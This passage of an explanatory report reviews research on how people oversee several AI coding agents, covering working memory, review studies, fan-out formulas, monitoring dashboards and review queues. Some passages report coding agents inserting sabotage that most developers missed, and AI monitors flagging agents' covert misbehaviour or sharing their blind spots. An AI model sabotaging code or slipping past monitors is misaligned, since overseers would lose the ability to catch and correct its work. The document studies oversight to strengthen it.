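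The improvement during the experiment is harder to explain by working-memory limits. People resolved 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were just as likely to do extra checking in both halves, but they recognized the defect much more often in the second. Their working memory can't have grown much in one session. Practice may have left more of it free, but people had also seen their results from the first half. One participant failed a task despite feeling confident, concluded that the questions might contain a trap, and checked more thoroughly afterwards.

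Some people also chose not to try very hard. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more if the stakes were high. A person like that may need a stronger reason to check, and someone who runs only generic tests may need better ideas about what could go wrong. A screen that made the requirements easier to remember would not help either of them much.

### Reviewers' memory spans and the size of a change

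Researchers measured code reviewers' memory before AI wrote much code. For *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019) added defects to three changes to a text editor and had 50 people, mostly professional developers, review them. Afterwards, 45 of the participants took a complex span test, which measures working memory.

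The researchers paid special attention to delocalized defects, which are impossible or much harder to find without combining information from several parts of the code. For example, one part of a program may supply two values in the wrong order for another part. The refund fault is similar, because the line that blocks a second refund looks wrong only to someone who knows that an order can have several returns.

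| | Correlation with all defects found | Correlation with delocalized defects found |
|---|---|---|
| Working-memory span | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Time spent reviewing | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Current reviewing practice | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Years of professional experience | 0.24 | 0.24 |

These correlations compare rankings. A value of 0.24 means that when two reviewers differed in both span and the number of delocalized defects they found, the one with the larger span found more in somewhat over 60% of cases. For defects that a reviewer could spot in one place, the correlation with span was about zero.

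This is the most direct evidence that working memory matters for in-depth checking, and it suggests that working memory matters much more for some faults than for others. But like the pilot studies, it only compares different people, and time spent reviewing was more closely related to success than working memory was. The changes contained up to ten defects each, far more than reviewers usually face, and the participants had never worked on the text editor.

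Baum and colleagues also found that people did worse on larger changes. Reviewers caught 59% of the defects in the small change, where they saw 31 lines of code, and 35% of those in the two larger ones, where they saw 233 and 490 lines. The defects weren't equally hard, so the researchers also compared defects of one type, in which two values were supplied in the wrong order. Reviewers caught this type 76% of the time in the small change. When the 490-line change was the first large one they reviewed, they caught one such defect in it only 36% of the time.

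A larger change might overload working memory, but people also spent much less time on each line. They averaged about 16 seconds per line for the small change, seven for the 233-line change and three for the 490-line change. If overload were the main cause, the extra code should have affected people with smaller memory spans more. Baum and colleagues found no reliable sign of this, though few of their participants had low memory scores. The drop may therefore have had as much to do with time or motivation as with memory.

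In everyday work, reviewers also pay less attention to each file when a change contains many files. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 proposed changes from 182 software projects. Each extra file in a change reduced the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would cut the odds by about 60%. Rahman et al. also describe an earlier experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, in which 106 people were 64% more likely to find a bug in the first file than in the last, and spent less time on later files.

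Splitting an agent's work into the smallest possible pieces may not be the best way to help reviewers. Rahman and colleagues found that files were least likely to need a later bug fix when they came from changes of around ten files, and that the risk was higher for very small and very large changes. They suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. These are patterns in project records, so other differences between the changes could explain them. Still, a reviewer could easily miss the refund fault for lack of context.

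### Reading code with AI help

*Beyond Productivity* (2026) points out that few studies have measured the mental load on professional developers who use AI in their real work. However, one laboratory study of students comes close to measuring how much attention they have left while reading code. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) gave 20 computer science students pieces of code about 30 to 70 lines long. The students read half of the pieces with Google's Gemini available to explain the code and half without it. Meanwhile, a small motor on their shoulder or arm vibrated every few seconds, and they had to press a button each time.

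With AI help, the students took 11.2% longer to respond to the vibrations, even though the researchers left out periods when the students were typing. They also missed about 7% of the vibrations, compared with 3% without AI. But they didn't report a significantly higher workload, and they scored almost the same on questions about the code (3.22 and 3.23 out of 4). The questions may have been too easy to show a benefit from the explanations.

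This suggests that a developer who asks an AI to explain the refund change could find the review no harder but have less attention left for an alert from the filter agent. However, White and colleagues measured how fast people noticed a vibration, not whether they forgot anything they already knew.

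## Following several AI agents at once

When the developer finishes the refund change, the other two agents still need attention. The test agent has waited twenty minutes for an answer about second refunds, and the filter agent has stopped with an error. To resume work with either one, the developer has to recover its goal, its progress and the pending decision.

### Leaving an agent and coming back

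The pending decision is probably the easiest of these to forget. The test agent's window still shows the question, but it doesn't show that the developer was leaning towards "yes", wanted to look at the returns policy first, and suspected that the answer would affect the refund agent too. A developer who comes back and sees only the question may answer it quickly and badly. Remembering the point an agent had reached doesn't help much if the agent has kept working, because the developer has to find out where it is now.

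The best-known account of resuming an interrupted task is Altmann and Trafton's *Memory for Goals* (2002). It treats a suspended goal like any other memory, which fades while the person does something else and then competes with more recent goals. People can strengthen the goal by rehearsing it before or during the interruption. A cue can also bring it back if they linked the cue to the goal before leaving and notice it when they return. On this account, a blinking row would remind the developer that the test agent needs attention, but it wouldn't bring back the half-made decision unless the developer had linked the row to that decision beforehand.

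Researchers often measure how much an interruption disrupts a task by the resumption lag, the time from the end of the interruption to the first action on the original task. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals* (2008), Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis interrupted people for up to a minute while they programmed a video recorder. People took longer to resume after longer interruptions and after more demanding ones, and a close review is both long and demanding.

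People can also resume in the wrong place. Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014), in *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, had people carry out steps in a fixed order. Interruptions averaging 4.4 seconds tripled how often people then did the wrong step, and interruptions averaging 2.8 seconds doubled it. Other kinds of mistakes did not increase, so people seem to have lost their place in the sequence but still known how to do the steps.

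Programmers at work can take much longer to resume a task after an interruption. Parnin and Rugaber (2011), in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, analysed 10,000 recorded sessions from 86 programmers. The programmer started editing code within a minute of coming back in only about one session in ten. Programmers may have spent some of the delay on email or on deciding what to do next, so forgetting may not explain all of it.

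None of these people were overseeing AI agents. If the results carry over, though, a shortage of memory is harder to distinguish from a shortage of time, because an overseer who has forgotten something can often reconstruct it from the agent's window, but doing so takes minutes they could have spent checking.

### Why developers run three sessions

Long and colleagues interviewed their 14 developers in June 2026. All worked in the researchers' own organization at Microsoft, and half were doctoral students on internships. Eight developers usually ran three sessions at once. Their individual maximums across the whole group ranged from three to eight simultaneous sessions, though one developer had also sent small, separate jobs to 20 sessions in the cloud.

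The developers mostly started extra sessions because they didn't want to wait for the first one. One who ran five or six at a time described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". In the time-based theory, people use pauses to restore what they are about to forget, so a developer who fills those pauses with other agents may have less chance to do this. Nobody has tested this with agents, and a pause spent on the phone might be no better for memory.

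All 14 interviewees found coordinating and monitoring their sessions a burden. Some came back to an agent and found it stalled, waiting for an answer to a question. Others lost track of which session was working on which feature. The interviews don't show how often either problem happened or whether checking something closely caused it.

Eleven of the developers reduced the problem by dividing the work so that agents wouldn't interfere with each other's output. One who had let tasks overlap spent more time reconciling the results than it would have taken to do the tasks one after another. But agents that work in separate files can still rely on the same mistaken rule, as the shop's refund and test agents could.

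Seven developers also kept text files of decisions and results, which they used to check what had happened and to give the next session background.

### Sixteen developers with and without a monitoring tool

Long and colleagues then built ParallelPilot, a tool that runs beside a developer's usual coding assistant. Before the agents start, a planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other and which would change the same file. While the agents work, the tool logs and summarizes each session. A dashboard shows what is running, what has finished and which agent needs an answer.

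In August 2026, 16 developers from the same company tried ParallelPilot. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. Each worked on two small apps, one for dating and one for shopping, using ParallelPilot for one and only Microsoft's Copilot for the other. The researchers varied the order and the pairing of app and tool. For each app, the developers had 20 minutes to complete six tickets, which are written requests for a change. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two others were linked because one depended on the other, and the last two were independent.

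| | Copilot only | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | 4.00 | 5.06 |
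| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The first three rows come from records of the sessions. The rest are the developers' own ratings from 1 to 7.

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their busiest. They also said that keeping track took much less effort. The speed gain could be an underestimate, because 14 of the 16 developers finished all six tickets with the tool and had nothing left to do. Six of the eight who used the tool first also said they applied what they had learned from it when they later worked without it.

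We can't tell which part of the tool helped. A developer who learns at the start that two tickets change the same file may save time even without looking at the dashboard again. The ratings also deserve some caution, because the developers knew which setup their colleagues had built, and Endsley's review gives little reason to trust people's ratings of their own awareness. Long and colleagues didn't stop the task to ask the developers what each agent was doing.

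### Better awareness without easier checking

The last two rows of the table show little change, and neither difference was statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed an improvement of half a point or more, so it doesn't show that the tool has no effect on control. It did detect gains of more than two points in noticing and overall awareness. When asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

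This makes sense, because the dashboard shows how far an agent has got, not whether its code is right. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even when a monitor warned developers about malicious code, 56% accepted it.

The dashboard may even have made some developers less familiar with the work. Two said that when they had to check sessions by hand, working out what each agent was doing helped them remember it. Another described the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation". These remarks fit the laboratory finding that people remember something more precisely if they deliberately think back to it. They also fit the developers' ratings, which improved by about one point for knowing what each agent was working on and by more than two and a half for awareness of overall progress.

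One developer noticed "a tendency to just keep going forward" with the tool, asking fewer follow-up questions and inspecting less deeply. So when a display frees working memory, the overseer may not use it for in-depth checking. They may run another agent instead.

That would be a reasonable choice if the agents' work were reliable, but we can't tell from the study whether it was. Developers didn't have to review any code. The researchers counted a ticket as completed once they had confirmed from the recordings and the code that someone had made the change, which is a much weaker check than testing the change for silent defects. The shop's refund change would probably have passed. If the same proportion of tickets contained silent defects with and without the tool, completing 63% more tickets per minute also meant producing 63% more silent defects per minute.

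The sessions were also short, and a developer can probably remember quite a lot about six small tickets for 20 minutes. Long and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated how hard it is to recover context in real work. The tool's summaries could be more valuable after a night's sleep or a long meeting, and losing touch with the code could also do more harm.

### What oversight looks like at work

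The scene in which a developer watches three agents and breaks off to review one of them leaves out much of what overseers do. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four kinds of oversight in their interviews:

- configuring an agent before giving it a task
- working out a plan with it
- watching it work
- reviewing what it has done

Researchers had mostly written about watching and reviewing. Planning and instructing happen before the agent has done anything, when the developer has fewer events to keep up with. In the shop, a standing instruction that every return gets exactly one refund might have prevented the fault. It would also have given the developer a written rule to check the code against twenty minutes later. But planning only helps with problems that somebody foresees.

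These interviews draw on a narrow group of developers. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as did everyone in both of Long and colleagues' studies. Dhanorkar and colleagues chose frequent users and expect less experienced people to have more trouble. Frequent users can suggest methods that might work, but they are a poor guide to how well an average employee oversees agents. The interviews also rely on developers' own accounts, and someone who skims most changes may not realize how much they skip.

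### "AI brain fry"

Surveys cover many more people but provide less detail about the work. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026), a *Harvard Business Review* article, introduced the phrase "AI brain fry" and described a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 full-time workers at large US companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity. They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

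Rogelberg (2026) recounts in *'AI brain fry' is real* that people whose AI work required a lot of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers reported higher productivity when they used up to three AI tools, and much lower productivity when they used four or more.

The last result is about tools, so it does not establish a limit of three agents per person. Someone could run eight agents in one tool, or use four tools one after another without keeping track of two things at once. "Oversight" is also a broad term here. Rogelberg's example of work that needs a lot of oversight is reading and interpreting text from a language model, which is closer to checking in depth than to following several agents.

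The wording of the question makes the answers hard to interpret. The question is whether people have ever felt this fatigue, so someone who had one bad afternoon counts the same as someone who feels it every day. To say yes, people also have to decide for themselves that AI caused their fatigue and that it exceeded their cognitive capacity.

ITPro, a technology news site, gives the figures by occupation: 26% in marketing, 18% in software engineering and development, and about 9% in management and leadership. If following coding agents were the main cause, we might expect software engineers to have the highest figure. But occupations differ in many other ways, including how willing people are to report being tired.

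The survey is decent evidence that overseeing AI feels like hard work to a sizeable minority, but it doesn't show memory loss, because nobody tested the respondents' memory. Mental fog could come from an overloaded working memory, but also from too many decisions, too little sleep or a day without breaks.

### Managing agents at Anthropic

Anthropic has studied its own employees, who use agents more heavily than most. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. They call human attention the bottleneck. Employees have responded with what the report calls meta-work, which includes monitoring chains of agents and building tools to see what agents are doing.

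Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about how complex systems fail, reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%. Some employees had one agent review another's output or sort other agents' requests for attention.

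The 22% is a share of sessions, not working hours. A developer who asks Claude to build a dashboard adds to it, but one who spends the afternoon reading the refund change in an ordinary editor may not. So the figure shows that managing agents has become a larger part of what employees use Claude for, but it doesn't measure how much checking they do or how well they do it.

Anthropic also estimated how long an employee would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives these figures:

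| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

A week has only 168 hours, so even an engineer with a perfect memory would not have time to read all of the agents' output. Much of it could be a record of routine steps, and an overseer who reads the right tenth may miss very little. But someone has to choose that tenth, usually without having read the rest.

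Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that waiting for human input made up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. An agent may wait because its overseer is reviewing another agent closely, or because the overseer is at lunch or in a meeting, so the figure can't show how much of the delay comes from close checking. Hochstein points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Waiting could do less harm than a hurried answer. If the test agent sits idle for an hour, the shop loses an hour of its work, but a hasty "yes" to its question would build the refund fault into the tests.

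An overseer deciding which agents can wait needs some idea of how much each request matters. Hochstein quotes an Anthropic engineer who compared the agents to children asking for help opening a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. In the shop, the filter agent's error and the test agent's question could both appear as "needs attention". The developer would have to open both to learn that the error affects only the order page, while the question concerns every refund the shop pays.

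## Dividing an overseer's time between scanning and checking

The developer has to decide how long each agent can go unwatched and which outputs to examine closely. Researchers who study robots and drones have a formula for the first decision, and it shows where memory affects the calculation. The second decision needs a different calculation, because an agent can appear to be running normally while producing faulty work.

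### How many agents one person can handle

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with the robot.

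**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose an agent can work alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While it works, the overseer has time to deal with four others, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

Five agents that each take up 20% of the overseer's time leave none to spare. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. The overseer could supervise three of these agents without passing that level, but not four.

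In-depth checking sharply reduces fan-out. An agent that works for 45 seconds, the median Anthropic measured, and then needs a twenty-minute review has a fan-out of 1.04. A developer can run three such agents only by letting them wait or by spending much less than twenty minutes reviewing most of their work.

It can also be hard to tell when an agent's neglect time is over. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that moves quickly towards its target but is heading into a dead end. The refund agent is in much the same position, because it is passing its tests but its design is wrong.

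Olsen and Goodrich name working memory as one limit on fan-out, since the person has to remember each robot's state and abilities. They expect this to lengthen interactions as the number of robots grows, and think the effort of regaining context probably limits fan-out more than anything else.

Suppose an interaction takes 3 minutes with one agent, and each additional agent adds half a minute because the overseer has more to keep track of. With three agents, an interaction takes 4 minutes, and the formula gives a limit of four agents. With four, it takes 4.5 minutes and the limit falls to 3.7, so the overseer can handle only three.

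An employer can also use the formula in reverse. Olsen and Goodrich suggest giving someone more robots than they can handle, counting at intervals how many are working acceptably, and using the average as the fan-out. If a developer keeps three agents productive on average and each can work alone for 12 minutes, then each takes up 12 ÷ (3 − 1) = 6 minutes of the developer's time. If the developer spends only 3 of those minutes dealing with the agent, the other 3 are spent on something else.

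### Waiting for someone who has lost track

Cummings and Mitchell account for such missing minutes by adding the time a drone spends waiting for its operator. It may wait while the operator works out what to do, while the operator deals with another drone, or because the operator doesn't realize it needs attention. They count the time spent working out what to do as interaction time and add the other two separately:

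**fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1**

Three minutes of waiting reduce the fan-out in the first example from 5 to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking targets. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Lost situation awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Including the waits reduced the estimated fan-out in the harder session by 36% even with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected, and by up to 67% with other software.

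Some operators forgot to fire at a target and left a drone circling. Others let one fly into a dangerous area without trying to redirect it, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the danger. The experiment doesn't separate forgetting from not noticing, so it can't show how much of the waiting was due to limited working memory.

In the study, something close to an in-depth check did crowd out attention to the overall situation. One version of the software highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested schedule changes. The people who used it fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of their drones. Only three people used each version, so this is a reason to look for the problem in AI oversight, not a measure of its size.

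The formula also treats an agent's waiting as if it took up the overseer's time. In the example with three agents, each cycle lasts 18 minutes and the overseer works for only nine of them. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness only if the operator was doing nothing else, so their operators were often free but didn't know a drone needed them. An alarm might help them more than a lighter workload. Waiting is more dangerous for a drone circling over enemy defences than for an idle coding agent.

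### A worked review hour

Fan-out doesn't measure how many faults an overseer finds. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an overseer has one hour to review 40 finished outputs, of which 5%, or two, are faulty. Scanning takes half a minute per output. A deep check takes 10 minutes and finds the fault in 80% of faulty outputs.

Scanning everything takes 20 minutes and leaves time for four deep checks. If scanning picks out 40% of the faulty outputs for those checks, the overseer finds 2 × 40% × 80% = 0.64 faults in an average hour. Without scanning, the overseer could check six random outputs and would find 6 × 5% × 80% = 0.24.

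Now suppose memory load reduces what scanning picks out to 30%. For example, the overseer might miss a conflict between two outputs because they have forgotten the first. They still do the same number of checks, but fewer are on faulty outputs. Alternatively, the overseer might remember everything but lose 10 minutes switching between tasks, which leaves time for three checks, each as well chosen as before.

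| How the hour goes | Deep checks | Checks that land on a faulty output | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six random checks, no scanning | 6 | 5% | 0.24 |
| Scan everything, then check four | 4 | 20% | 0.64 |
| The same, with memory load | 4 | 15% | 0.48 |
| The same, with 10 minutes lost to switching | 3 | 20% | 0.48 |
| Both losses | 3 | 15% | 0.36 |

Memory load and switching each reduce the number of faults found by a quarter, so an employer who counts only faults can't tell which is responsible. By counting completed checks, the employer would notice the lost time almost immediately, but the drop from 20% to 15% would take many hundreds of checks to detect reliably.

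Scanning is worth its 20 minutes only if the four outputs it selects include more than 15% of the faulty ones, the share that six random checks would cover on average. Four outputs chosen at random would include 10%. If every fault looked like success from the outside, as the one in the refund code does, scanning might do no better than random selection, and six random checks would be a better use of the hour. Memory load wouldn't matter much either, because scanning would have little benefit for it to reduce.

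The overseer can also vary the length of each check. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, assume that each extra minute of review finds less than the one before:

**chance of a remaining error = floor + (starting chance − floor) × e^(−skill × review time)**

The floor is the share of faults that no amount of review would find. If the floor is zero and a 10-minute check finds 80% of faults, a 5-minute check would find 55%. Twelve random 5-minute checks would then find 0.33 faults on average, compared with 0.24 for six 10-minute checks.

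This makes short checks look better than they may be. A reviewer who needs six minutes to understand a change will find very little in five, and in *Looks Fine to Me* people took almost 11 minutes on average to find and repair a silent defect. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) models a related problem, in which a person questions an AI over several rounds and divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the rounds, so each extra round leaves less effort for the others. In one worked case, with nine times as much effort, the maximum number of rounds that met the model's standard rose only from four to ten.

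### Choosing what to check

Random checks find few faults, but they are a simple way to estimate what other selection rules miss. Suppose the overseer in the worked example spends three checks on outputs that scanning picked out and one on a random output from the rest. The average number of faults found per hour falls from 0.64 to 0.51. The estimate of missed faults also builds slowly, since the random checks would find only about three faults in 100 such hours. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends sampling more heavily where an automated monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix of work.

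Checking the highest-stakes outputs makes sense when the possible harms differ greatly. If a fault in the order page would cost the shop £50 and one in the refund code £5,000, an equally good check of the refund code is worth more unless the order page is at least 100 times as likely to be faulty. But someone has to judge the stakes before checking, when they may not be obvious. For example, the filter agent's work looks harmless until the developer notices that it includes date code that invoices also use.

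Some errors are also much harder to fix than others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested whether a review queue should take this into account. They used 720 answers, half of them wrong, and a review capacity of 144. One queue put the answers most likely to be wrong first. The other ranked answers by that likelihood multiplied by how directly a reviewer could correct the error and how much the error mattered.

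| Queue | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers still uncorrected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Likelihood of error only | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Likelihood, ease of correction and impact | 60.0% | 71.6% |

With 144 reviews for 360 wrong answers, every queue had to leave at least 60% of the errors unreviewed. The combined queue did better because it selected about 102 errors that the evidence could correct, compared with 43. However, in a breakdown of one run, it reviewed none of the answers that overstated what their evidence covered. Across the experiment, it also left more harm uncorrected when errors were weighted by severity. A queue like this could miss the refund fault, which takes some thought to repair. The experiment used fixed rules, not human reviewers, to determine which errors would have been corrected.

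*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) tests reviewing the cases where a person's opinion is most likely to improve the decision. Under one set of rewards, this beat reviewing the AI's closest calls at every review budget, but under another it had no consistent advantage. So a selection rule that works for one job may not suit another where errors have different consequences.

Irreversible actions need a check before the agent takes them. Jarmak recommends permanent human approval for those that could do serious harm, however good the agent's record. Nobody has to estimate how likely a fault is to apply this rule, but the software must be able to stop the agent. An audit of an approval queue that Jarmak had built found scripts that kept running if a required component was missing. The rule also doesn't prevent harmful changes that someone could reverse but hasn't noticed, like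 the refund change.

AI monitors can scan every case and pass a few to a person. Jarmak describes an experiment by Kale and colleagues in which this approach raised detection of agents' covert misbehaviour by about 15% compared with having people oversee every case, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. But at that rate, a million harmless actions would produce 10,000 false alarms. If the monitor also caught 100 real faults, about 99 in every 100 flags would be false, and people might stop taking them seriously.

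The opposite danger is that the monitor misses a fault for the same reason the agent made it. Rules based on an AI's own uncertainty carry the same risk. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) divides the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects and directs human effort to those where the AI is least certain. An overseer who checked only the uncertain parts of each output could save a lot of time, but would miss anything the AI got confidently wrong.

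An overseer can also adjust the rule as results come in. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, moved human checks towards tasks where the AI proved harder to correct. In two tests, their method produced estimates as accurate as those from an even spread of checks, with up to 22.7% and 4.5% fewer human labels. However, a rule designed for accurate estimates may not be the best one for catching individual faults.

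### Alternating or working in blocks

In the example hour, the overseer scans all 40 outputs and then makes four checks. This order needs few switches between scanning and checking, and it lets the overseer compare every output before choosing which to check. It also resembles the experiments in which people learned a whole list before starting another task. Once they had learned the list, the pace of the other task mostly stopped mattering. But an agent that asks a question just after the scan could wait 40 minutes for an answer.

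The overseer could instead work in four rounds, scanning ten outputs and checking one in each. An agent would wait much less, but the overseer would have to choose the most suspicious output in each batch rather than the four most suspicious overall. If both faulty outputs were in the same batch, at least one would go unchecked. Finding one's place after each return to scanning also takes time. If the three extra returns took about three minutes each, the overseer would lose enough time for nearly one deep check.

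No one seems to have tested these arrangements directly in AI oversight. Separate blocks of scanning and checking probably suit a pile of finished work, which won't change while the overseer reads. Alternating makes more sense when agents are still running. Neglect time, which is how long an agent can safely go without attention, then gives a rough limit on how long to check before scanning again. If it is 12 minutes, a 20-minute review needs a pause for scanning, preferably at the end of a function rather than halfway through tracing it.

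Early scans may be particularly useful. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The median fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before it showed was 67% of the run. In an hour-long run, that would mean a fault at about 11 minutes that stayed hidden for another 40. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure, but the agents usually ignored it.

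An overseer who scanned at 15 minutes might notice that evidence, but only if they read for contradictions, not just for status. All of these runs failed, so they don't show how often a successful run would look equally suspicious at that point.

The overseer also needs a way to decide which agent to look at next. Olsen and Goodrich compare three:

- Taking each robot in turn requires no decision, but a robot in trouble may have to wait through several that are fine.
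- Letting the person choose leads to better choices, but takes more effort as the number of robots grows.
- Letting software pick the neediest robot saves that effort, unless it measures need badly. A robot with a broken wheel would keep coming up even if the best decision was to abandon it.

The person may also take longer to understand a robot's situation when software has chosen it without giving a reason.

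### Human review as a limited supply

Recent research increasingly treats human review as something an organization can run out of. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how much of it different AI systems would need. They had 16 systems answer 750 questions about medical records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system also stated how confident it was. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician, and the organization would accept the rest:

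**reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy after review**

The researchers chose the confidence levels using half of the cases and tested them on the other half. The target was 76% reliability, and a system met it only if the lower end of its margin of error was also at least 76%. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy needed quite different amounts of review:

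| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with no review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Cases sent for review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest review accuracy that still meets the target | 80.5% | 67.7% |

At 10 minutes per review, 100 cases would take a person about six and a half hours with GPT-5.4 and just under five with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's cases would take less time because its stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

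However, no clinicians reviewed these cases, and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. If memory load or haste reduced accuracy to 75%, Sonnet 5 would still meet the target at the same confidence level, but GPT-5.4 wouldn't. An employer therefore needs to know how accurate its reviewers are at their actual workload before relying on such a calculation.

A system with a better confidence signal can still need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide to whether its answers were right, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. Systems tend to repeat the same few confidence percentages, which limits where an organization can set the cut-off for review. The nearest usable cut-off for Qwen sent far more cases to review than the target required.

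Bartolucci and Vivo model what happens when work queues for a reviewer. Their formula for the average wait, with one reviewer, comes to:

**average wait = arrival rate × average squared task time ÷ [2 × (1 − arrival rate × average task time)]**

Squaring the times gives long tasks a lot of weight. If tasks arrive at random, one every two hours on average, and each takes exactly one hour by hand, the average wait is 30 minutes. With AI, a review takes 15 minutes, but one task in 20 comes back and needs eight hours of repair. The average human time per task falls from 60 minutes to 39, yet the average wait rises to about 77 minutes.

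In their model, a reviewer with a growing queue sensibly checks fewer outputs and spends less time on each check, because every minute of checking delays the rest of the queue. Some of the errors that get through come back as repairs and lengthen the queue. Even a reviewer with perfect memory would check less carefully under this pressure, so a drop in care during busy periods is not by itself evidence of overloaded working memory.

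If the workload keeps growing, hiring more reviewers only delays overload. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) models institutions such as patent offices, where the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the available review time. If the time needed grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical, and its growth rates are assumptions. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) adds that reviewers and AI use come out of the same budget, so a company that spends more on agents may have less left for the people who check their work.

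*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load for each person and level of risk. When the load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Developers can limit their load by starting fewer agents, whereas a patent office can't easily control how many applications arrive. If each check takes 10 minutes, a developer who intends to check every output in depth can accept at most six outputs an hour.

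## Using records, displays and helpers to carry part of the load

When an employer can't reduce the number of agents, the overseer can still reduce how much they have to remember by writing things down, using a better display, or getting help from a colleague or another AI system. All of these take time, and some lead people to check less.

### What a note saves and costs

If the developer writes down the test agent's question, they can stop holding it in mind while they read the refund code. In *Let it go*, Dupre and Ball (2026) tested whether people stop thinking about something once they trust a reminder. In the study, 320 students judged whether strings of letters were real words. They also learned a few word pairs, such as DUNE and MANOR. If DUNE came up later, they had to press a key and type MANOR.

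The researchers promised some students that the pairs would be on the screen when needed, and never mentioned reminders to others. They kept the promise in the first round, but in the second they withheld the reminders from half of the students who expected them.

| Second round | Promised reminders | Never promised reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking about the word pairs while waiting | About 15% of the time | About 40% |
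| Thinking about the task in front of them | About 75% | About 50% |
| Correct responses with reminders | 76% | Never had any |
| Correct responses without reminders | 15% | 24% to 29% |

A trusted reminder frees attention for other work, but if it disappears, people who rely on it may be worse off than those who never had one. Trust also took time to develop. In the first round, students who expected reminders thought about the pairs roughly as much as everyone else. A new dashboard may therefore do little to relieve the developer's working memory until it has proved reliable, and by then a frozen status line could do more harm.

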